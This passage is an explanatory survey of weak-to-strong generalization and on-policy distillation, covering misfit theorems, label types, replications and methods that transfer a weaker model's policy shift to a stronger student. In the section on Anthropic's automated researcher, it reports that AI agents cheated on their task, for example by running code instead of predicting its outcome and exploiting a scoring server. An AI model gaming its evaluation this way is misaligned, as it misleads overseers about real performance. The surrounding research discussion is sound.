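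In the most extreme test, which again used language models, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own. The student could then copy its supervisor by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though results with the confidence loss varied widely between tasks.

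### Why the gain equals the disagreement that remains

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a relation between the student's improvement and its misfit, the disagreement with the teacher that remains after training. The paper studies regression, where models predict numbers and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. If we picture each model as a point whose coordinates are its predictions on different inputs, the squared distance between two points measures how much the models disagree.

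Suppose that, in a plane, the truth is at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (3, 4), so the teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. Training moves it to the point on that axis closest to the teacher, which is (3, 0), where its squared error is 9. Its remaining squared disagreement with the teacher is 16, which is also the difference between their squared errors. A student that can represent every point in the plane moves to (3, 4) and has the same error as the teacher.

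The student in this example never had access to the truth. It improved because it couldn't represent the vertical part of the teacher's error, but it copied the horizontal part in full.

The general proof needs only a few lines. Call the truth $g$, the teacher $w$ and the trained student $s$. Assume that the set of functions the student can represent contains $g$, and that it is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Then every point $s + t(g-s)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1 is also available to the student. Training chose $s$ as the closest point to $w$, so none of these points is closer:

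$$\|w-s\|^2 \le \|w-s\|^2 - 2t\,\langle w-s,\; g-s\rangle + t^2\|g-s\|^2.$$

Subtracting $\|w-s\|^2$ from both sides, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\langle w-s,\, g-s\rangle \le 0$. Seen from the student, the teacher and the truth therefore lie at a right angle or wider. Expanding $\|w-g\|^2$ around $s$ and using this fact gives the misfit inequality:

$$\underbrace{\|s-g\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\|w-g\|^2}_{\text{teacher's error}} - \underbrace{\|s-w\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

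The student must be able to represent the truth. If the truth in the example is at (0, 3) instead, the teacher's squared error is 10 and the student, still at (3, 0), has an error of 18. The set of points the student can represent must also be convex. With the truth at (0, 0), a student that can represent only (0, 0) and (6, 4) moves to (6, 4) because it is closer to the teacher, and its error is 52. Finally, training must reach the representable point closest to the teacher. A student stuck at (−10, 0) disagrees with its teacher far more than one at (3, 0), but it isn't better. Disagreement alone is therefore not evidence that a student has improved.

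The convexity assumption holds for regression when developers train only a network's last linear layer. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of their result with small error terms for finite data and for students that can only approximate the truth. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the improvement almost exactly matched the misfit.

*Relating Misfit to Gain* extended the result to classification, where the misfit is a KL divergence. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) is its full title, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proved a similar inequality independently. For a student trained with reverse KL under the same kinds of assumption, they showed that

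$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{student}) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}).$$

The last term is the reverse KL between student and teacher, the same kind of quantity that on-policy distillation minimises at every token. The guaranteed gain therefore equals the loss that training failed to remove. Yao and colleagues also proved a Pinsker-type bound for the loss on the true labels, so any possible gain disappears as the student comes to agree with the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a strong model shouldn't train for too long on weak labels.

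### Theory without the convexity assumption

Most classifiers break the convexity assumption, because the step that turns raw scores into probabilities bends the set of functions they can represent. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both this assumption and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. They averaged over the randomness in training, such as which examples the teacher happened to learn from, and obtained

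$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon.$$

The extra term $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero as the student approaches the average of all the teachers that could have led to the same student. A student that matches this average avoids its own teacher's accidental errors, much as a majority vote cancels the independent errors of several experts, but it keeps any error that all the teachers share.

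For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, Xu and colleagues proved that a large enough student approaches this average while a positive misfit remains. So a larger student doesn't always copy its teacher more closely. The student that can reach every point in the plane has no such penalty. In a related result, Moniri and Hassani (2025) found in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can compensate for a teacher trained with too weak a penalty.

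Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied random-feature networks, in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer trains. They proved that a large student can beat a small teacher if the student's training stops early, and derived limits on how much better than the teacher it can become.

### Whether richer labels make mistakes easier to copy

A probability contains more information about a teacher than a yes-or-no answer does. If a teacher calculates a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two features and converts it into a probability, its probabilities on two suitable inputs are enough to solve for both weights, because each gives a linear equation. Two yes-or-no answers show only whether each score is above or below zero, and infinitely many pairs of weights fit those answers. A student that sees probabilities (soft labels) can therefore reconstruct the teacher, errors included, from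 much less data than one that sees only answers (hard labels).

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained teachers on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and stopped some early, when these had memorised their own pairs but not yet learned the rule. Students of the same design, trained on these teachers' probabilities softened with a temperature of 10, ended up with the teachers' poor accuracy on new pairs, despite training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as hard ones, students with enough data learned the rule and beat their teachers.

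This experiment clearly shows that a teacher's probabilities can hold a student back when its hard labels don't. But the teachers had memorised their training pairs perfectly, so the hard labels were all correct. A weak supervisor's hard labels contain mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show how well a student resists them.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 3-billion-parameter one. Adding hard labels to the teacher's probabilities improved the student but made it imitate the teacher less closely. By contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that replacing the teacher's probabilities with hard labels in image classification reduced the benefit of distillation, especially when data were scarce. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture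 Model* (2025) found that soft labels had only a small advantage in linear self-distillation. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) argue from a theoretical model that weak supervisors should provide their raw scores when available, even though the supervisors in that model perform close to random guessing.

These findings could all be true. Richer labels let a student learn more about its teacher from each example, which helps when the teacher is good or data are scarce and hurts when the student should surpass the teacher. But none of these experiments compared training a strong language model on a weaker model's full probabilities with training it on only the weaker model's answers. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and hard labels for chess, so their results don't separate the effect of the label type from the effect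 of the task. There are good theoretical reasons to think that dense probabilities make a weak teacher's errors easier to copy, but little experimental evidence.

Yao and colleagues tested the direction of the KL divergence more directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 models on smaller GPT-2 models' judgments about which answers were more harmless or more helpful. Reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all twelve comparisons, each averaged over three runs. A second family of small models showed similar trends.

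Their explanation relies on reverse KL's tendency to concentrate a student on one peak of the teacher's distribution. That tendency matters less with only two possible answers, since a student can match any pair of probabilities exactly. The difference in how strongly the two losses push the student may explain more. Reverse KL pushes an undecided student harder than forward KL does, but pushes a confident student less. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.4. Forward KL pushes the student's log-odds down with a strength of 0.5, and reverse KL with only 0.23. If the student is undecided at 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.9, reverse KL pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.55, compared with 0.4 for forward KL.

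This advantage probably depends on stopping early, because both losses have the same minimum if the student can match the teacher. Yao and colleagues trained for a single pass over 4,000 examples. They also warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise, and note that their models were small.

On-policy distillation gives the student much more to copy than any of these experiments did. Burns and colleagues provided one label per example, whereas a teacher in distillation can score a thousand tokens in a single answer. This extra supervision makes it harder for the student to avoid learning the teacher's mistakes.

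### What the weaker model knows that the stronger one does not

A strong student can also learn something new from a weak teacher. Suppose that on 100 questions the student alone gets 70 right and the teacher gets 60, and that both get 45 of the same questions right. The teacher gets 15 right that the student misses, and the student gets 25 right that the teacher misses. A student that learned those 15 without losing its own 25 would get 85 right. If it imitated the teacher exactly, it would gain the 15 but lose the 25, and get 60 right.

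The third mechanism in Moniri and Hassani's analysis is roughly that the student learns easy, task-specific features from the teacher and uses its own broader pretraining for difficult features that the teacher cannot represent. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a model in which a strong student likewise learns one task from a specialised weak teacher while keeping its knowledge of other tasks.

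Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that weak-to-strong gains were larger when the supervisor and the student made less similar mistakes, so such complementary knowledge matters in practice. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which would leave a supervisor with less to add.

A weak model can also teach a stronger one to reason step by step. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) fine-tuned stronger students, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on step-by-step solutions written by weaker models. The students improved at reasoning, with results comparable to or better than those of reinforcement learning, which takes more compute. Weak teachers that reasoned step by step produced better students than larger teachers that did not, even when the larger teachers were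 more accurate.

This looks like the opposite of what Feng and colleagues saw when R1-Distill-7B lost accuracy under plain distillation from the smaller JustRL-1.5B. R1-Distill-7B had already learned to reason at length, so the weaker model had no new habit to teach it and could only pass on worse choices. A student that hasn't yet learned to write out its reasoning can gain a lot by copying that habit and applying it with its own greater knowledge. The form of supervision also differs between the two experiments, since fine-tuning on written solutions doesn't give the student the teacher's probabilities. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

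Here, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit should end once the student has learned the teacher's way of working. Further imitation would begin to pass on the teacher's limitations.

### Results since 2024

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language-task experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Attempts to increase the gain mostly failed. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The group notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect from this loss at similar model sizes. Training a fresh copy of the student on its training data, relabeled by the original student, didn't consistently help either.

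The highest scores come from methods that AI agents designed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised by the same small Qwen1.5 model. The Qwen3 model had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

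Most of the agents' successful methods use the student's own opinion to decide which weak labels to believe. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the untrained student's opinion as a starting estimate and the supervisor's label as uncertain evidence. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8, and a supervisor that is right 60 percent of the time chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

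$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73.$$

The student then trains on a target of 0.73 for A, although the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were right 90 percent of the time, the target for A would fall to 0.31, which favors B. The real method estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for each example, without using correct labels.

The score of 0.97 overstates what weak supervision achieved by itself. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct labels and returned a PGR. They never saw those labels, but they could keep whatever scored well. They also found ways to cheat, such as running code instead of predicting whether it would work, and the researchers disqualified the cases of cheating they detected.

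Tests on other data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code. When they applied the method based on Bayes' rule to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within noise. They attribute this to the weak preferences they extracted from the base model, and think better ways of asking the model for its preferences might work.

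Other researchers have removed the supervisor. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts with a pretrained model's own labels for a set of questions and repairs any logical contradictions among them. It then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on all groups but one, relabels the remaining group with the trained model, and repeats. Over many rounds, this favours labels that the model can predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others without external labels have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It describes the full process as semi-supervised because the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of human text.

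If a model can reach that level without a supervisor, a weak supervisor's labels may contribute little beyond identifying the task. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the datasets usually used to test these methods are too easy in three respects. Truth is the most prominent feature that separates the answers, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, then tested both label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions to improve performance on hard ones. No method performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

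### Elicited ability or a favourable test

Burns and colleagues interpret their results as elicitation, meaning that the labels draw out an ability the student already has. Several of their experiments support this. The largest models, given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, did about as well on many language tasks as after fine-tuning, so much of the ability was there beforehand. They also trained a linear classifier to read correct answers from a model's internal features. It was right 72 percent of the time on the original model and 78 percent on a model fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model.

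The same evidence suggests the test may have been favourable. A model that can nearly solve a task from five examples needs little supervision. Its pretraining text probably included similar questions with good human answers, whereas nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future system to learn from. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with two image models pretrained on pictures without labels. Their supervisor was an older network that classified 56.6 percent of images correctly. The students reached 60.7 and 64.2 percent, compared with the 63.7 and 74.9 percent they would have reached with correct labels. So elicitation can work without answers in the pretraining data, at least for recognising objects.

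A more serious difference is that pretraining teaches language models to imitate people but not small language models. A future student may therefore predict its human supervisor's errors as easily as students did when the prompt included their supervisor's verdict, and those students gained almost nothing. This makes PGR values from model supervisors a poor forecast of PGR values from human ones, even though elicitation probably explains the gains measured so far.

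EleutherAI describes the student's choice between the truth and the supervisor's habits in terms of probability. The labels favour the habits, which explain the wrong labels as well as the right ones. The student can still learn the truth if its pretraining makes that far more likely to begin with. Suppose the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, and each informative label doubles the odds of the habits relative to the truth. After ten such labels, the odds are about even. Supervision on every token could supply that much evidence within a single answer.

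Developers cannot tell from the supervisor's labels whether a student has generalised as intended. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model has, someone must verify that with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

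## Using a weaker model's token scores as a direction instead of a target

A stronger student can improve using a weaker model's token scores if training uses how reinforcement learning changed the weaker model's probabilities, rather than the final probabilities. R1-Distill-7B lost accuracy when it imitated the smaller JustRL-1.5B. It gained 6.4 points on AIME 2024 when Feng and colleagues instead shifted its probabilities in the direction that reinforcement learning had shifted JustRL-1.5B's. Both methods score every token, but only imitation pulls the student toward the smaller model's accuracy. In nearly all the successful experiments of this kind, a program had checked answers at some stage, and those checks supplied the information that the teacher's final probabilities lacked.

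### How two checkpoints encode a reward

Reinforcement learning on a language model often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

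The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

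The left side is the policy shift. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the difference between two answers' shifts equals the difference between their rewards, divided by $\beta$. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can therefore work out how the reward ranked the answers without seeing the reward. Direct Preference Optimization, a common way of training on human preferences, relies on the same identity.

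An answer's shift is the sum of its tokens' shifts, so the two checkpoints also provide a score for every token. Treating each token's shift as that token's reward is an approximation, because it ignores how the token affects what comes later. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the identity for single tokens by assuming that each token has its own reward. It also notes that the two models supplying the shift can be separate from the model that receives it.

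The identity is exact only if reinforcement learning reached the best possible policy, and *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) notes that a run of limited length may not reach it. The shift also leaves out what happened between the checkpoints. If a token's probability rose early in training and later fell back to its starting value, its shift is zero.

### Copying a level or copying a change

Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, and reinforcement learning raised a weak model's probability for the right one from 0.3 to 0.5. The odds of the right token (its probability divided by the other token's) rose from 3/7 to 1, a factor of 7/3. A strong student gives the right token a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4. Matching the weak model would lower the student's probability to 0.5, while multiplying the student's odds by 7/3 would raise them to about 9.33, a probability of about 0.90.

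On a problem with ten such steps, the student starts with an 11 percent chance of getting them all right. Matching the weak model reduces that chance to 0.1 percent, while applying the shift instead raises it to 36 percent.

| Weak model's probability for the right token, before → after | Student at the start | Student after matching | Student after applying the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
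| 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the weak model is usually wrong and learned nothing, so its errors cancel out in the subtraction and don't affect the student. In the third row, the weak model learned something wrong, perhaps because the grader rewarded lucky guesses. The student gets worse, though less than it would by matching the weak model, and applying the shift at double strength would take it down to 0.42. Comparing the two checkpoints doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. In the last row, the student starts behind the weak model and gains more from copying the weak model's level than from copying its change.

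A shift also does not shrink as the student learns, unlike the reward in plain distillation, which falls to zero as the student approaches the teacher. In the first row, the shift stays at +0.51 for the right token and −0.34 for the wrong one, whatever probabilities the student gives them. With no other term in the loss, training would keep pushing the student toward certainty, so methods that use the shift as a reward or target need something to limit how far the student moves.

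### Continuing past the teacher

ExOPD, from *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extends the shift beyond the teacher. Feng and colleagues' Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD, from *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, both apply a small model's shift to a larger student. OPRD, from *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, uses the shift only to adjust updates that come from a verifier. The table gives the methods' main mathematics results in percent.

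| Method | Test | Student before training | Teacher | Plain distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExOPD | Four competitions | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Direct-OPD | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 51.3 | About 50 | 63.1 |
| W2S-OPD | Four competitions | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
| OPRD | Four benchmarks | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 51.9 |

In the OPRD row, the trained students' scores are averages over five training checkpoints, while the teacher and the untrained student each have a single score. The rows use different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

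ExOPD starts from the fact that plain distillation is already a form of reinforcement learning with a policy shift as its reward. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for any third model. Adding and subtracting the third model's log-probability gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

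The first term on the right rewards the student for following the shift from the reference to the teacher, and the second penalises it for leaving the reference. Because the two terms have equal weight, the reference cancels out and the best policy is the teacher itself. ExOPD multiplies the first term by a factor $\lambda$. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the target becomes

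$$\log \pi_T + (\lambda - 1)\left(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1.25$, the student's target is 25% further from the reference than the teacher is. If the reference gives the right token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the target is 0.55. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the same target at each position.

Yang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student and the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics as the teacher. Plain distillation brought the student to about the teacher's level, consistent with the ceiling argument, and ExOPD brought it 2 points above the teacher. On coding, the ExOPD student beat the teacher by 0.9 points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher from 46.0 to 46.9, while the student reached 48.0 after 50 steps of ExOPD.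 When the teacher was a larger model that scored 59.7, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 45.3 with ExOPD and 42.6 with plain distillation, so extrapolation still helped but left the student far below its teacher.

ExOPD goes beyond the teacher by extrapolating from the answer checks that trained the teacher. It assumes that more training would have moved the teacher in the same direction. The developers chose $\lambda = 1.25$ after comparing benchmark scores at several values, so graded answers also helped decide how far to extrapolate. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and performance could fall. The developers suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose shift is too large for reasons unrelated to quality. The student also wrote longer answers as $\lambda$ increased.

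### Moving a small model's training to a larger student

Direct-OPD separates the models that supply the shift from the one that receives it. Write $\pi_S$ for the student before training, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}$ for the small model after and before reinforcement learning. The student's reward is the small model's shift, with a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for moving away from $\pi_S$. The ideal result is

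$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the earlier calculation, which took the student from 0.8 to 0.90. With $\alpha = 2$ the student would reach only 0.86, and with 0.5 it would reach 0.96. No value is right for every pair, because the size of the shift depends on the penalty used to train the small model, which can't be determined from the checkpoints. Feng and colleagues therefore raise $\alpha$ by 1 percent at each step where the average shift over the student's likely tokens is positive, and lower it by 1 percent where the average is negative.

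The shift from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B improved all three students that were tested with it. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B, which began at 72.5 percent on AIME 2024, 21 points above JustRL-1.5B, and rose to 77.6. On AIME 2025 it rose from 65.6 to 68.8. Each test has only thirty problems, so the 5-point gain on AIME 2024 is about one and a half problems, but the scores average 32 attempts at each problem and every student improved on both years' tests. A second pair of small models, from a different developer's training process, also improved the two students tested with it.

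Becoming more like the small model does not fully explain the students' improvement. Feng and colleagues tracked how many of each student's sixteen or so most probable tokens were also among the small model's. This overlap rose for R1-Distill-7B, which comes from the same family as the small model, but stayed low for the Qwen3 students, which also improved.

Direct-OPD also saved computation. On 32 processors, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B. Transferring the smaller model's shift to R1-Distill-7B took another 4 hours on eight processors. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, R1-Distill-7B scored higher with the transferred shift than with its own reinforcement learning.

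Of these methods, this one comes closest to weak supervision of a strong student, because the small model was worse at the task and the student never saw a reward or an answer key. But the small model's reinforcement learning used a program that checked final answers, and the shift carried the effect of those checks to the larger model. The method therefore depends on having tasks that a program can grade, even if only the small model attempts them.

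Moving the student further in the small model's direction does not always improve its score. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers of up to 2,000 tokens and, in a separate run, up to 6,000. The 6,000-token run moved the student further in that direction but scored lower, 45.6 compared with 48.8. They suspect the cause is the later parts of long answers, where the text looks unlike anything the small models would write. There, the shift can be large even when both checkpoints give a token almost no probability. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with the logarithm in ordinary distillation.

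W2S-OPD uses the shift to build a new teacher. Write $z_{\text{base}}$ for the logits of a frozen copy of the student, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ for those of a better and a worse small model. The new teacher's probabilities are

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right),$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The idea comes from an earlier technique for steering a large model while it writes. At a single position, this proxy teacher is the same as Direct-OPD's ideal result if the strength of the shift is the same. The training differs, because W2S-OPD distils the student toward the proxy in the ordinary way, so the loss reaches zero when the student matches it.

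In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off, and the small models were Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. Calling the teacher weak is misleading here, because it scored 48.8 percent on the competitions, compared with the student's 17.0 before training. Most of the student's gain was therefore catching up to a smaller but better model. Still, W2S-OPD took the student 3 points past the teacher, while plain distillation left it 2.3 points short. On coding, the student reached 60.9 with W2S-OPD, above plain distillation's 58.7 but just below the teacher's 61.5.

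W2S-OPD also preserved the student's other abilities slightly better than plain distillation did. After training on mathematics, the student's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 26.3 to 27.0 with W2S-OPD and fell to 25.9 with plain distillation. These differences are small, but they fit the argument that training a student to match a small model can pass on the small model's limitations in areas the training wasn't meant to change.

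### Letting a verifier choose the direction

OPRD gives the weak model a smaller role. The student attempts each problem several times, and a verifier grades the attempts. This produces an ordinary reinforcement-learning update, which at each token is a vector $g$ with one entry for each possible next token. Write $d$ for the weak model's policy shift at the same position, centred on zero and scaled to length 1. OPRD replaces the update with

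$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d.$$

The term $(d \cdot g)\,d$ is the part of the update that lies along the weak model's direction. The default $\lambda = 0.5$ increases this part by 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, if the weak model's direction is (1, 0), an update of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). An update of (−2, 1), which moves against the weak model, becomes (−3, 1). OPRD therefore also strengthens the student's departures from the weak model when the verifier supports them. It phases in this second effect gradually because early updates are unreliable.

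If $g$ is zero, so is $\tilde g$. The weak model cannot start an update or continue one after the verifier's reward stops producing it, so it doesn't set a level for the student to match. It speeds up training, but all the information beyond the teacher's comes from the verifier's grades of the student's own attempts.

The fairest comparison is therefore with reinforcement learning that uses the same grades. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student, reinforcement learning alone averaged 39.4 percent on mathematics, reinforcement learning combined with plain distillation averaged 44.0, and OPRD averaged 51.9. These scores are averaged over checkpoints, which favours methods that learn quickly, so they don't show how far apart the students were at the end. The learning curves do show plain distillation levelling off near the teacher's performance while OPRD kept improving.

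On a set of logic puzzles, a weak teacher that solved 29 percent helped an 8-billion-parameter student reach about 88 percent. As training went on, the student's updates overlapped less and less with the teacher's direction, so the teacher mattered most at the start.

Relying on a verifier also works poorly when nearly all of a student's attempts get the same grade, because the grades then give it little to learn from. This happened with a 1.7-billion-parameter student that wrote mostly invalid answers. OPRD stayed below 20 percent on the puzzles, while plain distillation from a larger teacher reached 40.5 percent.

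The weak model's direction can also mislead the student. On one puzzle task, reinforcement learning had mainly taught the weak model to write shorter answers. OPRD amplified this effect, and the student levelled off at 52.5 percent, below the score from reinforcement learning alone. To fix this, someone had to notice the problem and measure the shift from a later checkpoint, taken after the weak model's answers had already become shorter. The student then reached 89.5 percent.

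*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) similarly takes the size of each update from the student's own changes and uses the teacher only to decide which directions to keep. It does so because the teacher and student differed more on style than on mathematics, which makes the size of their difference a poor measure of how much a token matters.

### Conflicting results

Direct-OPD did worse than plain distillation in OPRD's experiments, which covered AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle and again used checkpoint averages.

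| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2 |
| Teacher | 44.0 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 |
| Plain distillation | 45.7 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 60.8 |

Part of the explanation may be that these students began far behind their teachers, whereas the students that Feng and colleagues trained with JustRL-1.5B's shift began close to JustRL-1.5B or above it. Copying helps a student more when it is behind, as the last row of the two-token example shows. In Feng and colleagues' second pair, the teacher was 16 to 24 points ahead of its students on AIME 2024. Direct-OPD improved those students too, but they finished at least 11 points below the teacher. However, W2S-OPD has the same ideal target as Direct-OPD and did better than plain distillation, so the direction itself was probably useful. The strength of the shift and the details of training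 are more likely causes. The researchers took the settings for both methods from the original papers, although they describe the methods as sensitive to those settings.

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) got the opposite result in *D²-OPD*. Direct-OPD beat plain distillation in all three of their comparisons, by 4.0 to 6.5 points. ExOPD scored lower than plain distillation in one of them, at 33.8 percent versus 38.9. In that comparison they had no earlier checkpoint of the teacher, so they used the shift from the untrained student to a much larger teacher, which mixed the effects of training with differences between the two models.

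W2S-OPD's results vary too. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, 2026) tested W2S-OPD with a strong teacher as the better model and a weak teacher as the worse one. On a hard mathematics test, it raised a student's score from 16.8 to 25.5 percent, more than any other method they tried. On question answering with a Llama student, it lowered exact-match accuracy from 54.2 to 3.4 percent, mainly because the student stopped formatting its answers correctly. Ignoring formatting, accuracy was still just 34.7 percent.

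These comparisons show that a useful direction doesn't guarantee a better student, but they are too small and too dependent on settings to show which method is best.

### When the direction leads too far

The coefficient that sets the strength of extrapolation multiplies a shift whose size varies by position, so the same coefficient can move the target much further at some positions than at others. Fang and colleagues show that the target can then favour tokens the teacher almost never writes, even if the shift is accurate on average.

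Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001, and an error makes the token's shift 0.5 too high compared with the alternatives. ExOPD's usual setting adds a quarter of the shift, so the error raises the token's odds by only 13 percent. With a coefficient of 19, the largest D²-OPD's default setting allows, the same error multiplies the odds by about 13,000 and raises the token's probability to 0.93.

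D²-OPD prevents this with a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at every position. If the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of $\rho$, the target can give them at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\rho = 0.001$, that is 0.25, so the rare token can no longer dominate. The direction combines the teacher's shift from its earlier checkpoint with the gap between the untrained student and the teacher. It gives more weight to whichever is smaller at each position.

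With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, D²-OPD averaged 47.2 percent on three competitions, compared with 27.6 for plain distillation. Removing extrapolation lowered the score to 34.2, while removing only the distance limit lowered it to 42.7, so most of the benefit came from extrapolating past the teacher. However, the teacher scored 77.8, and the teachers in the other two comparisons were also far ahead of their students. The experiments therefore show that a target beyond the teacher can help a student catch up, but they don't test whether a bounded target takes a student past its teacher. Each result also comes from a single training run.

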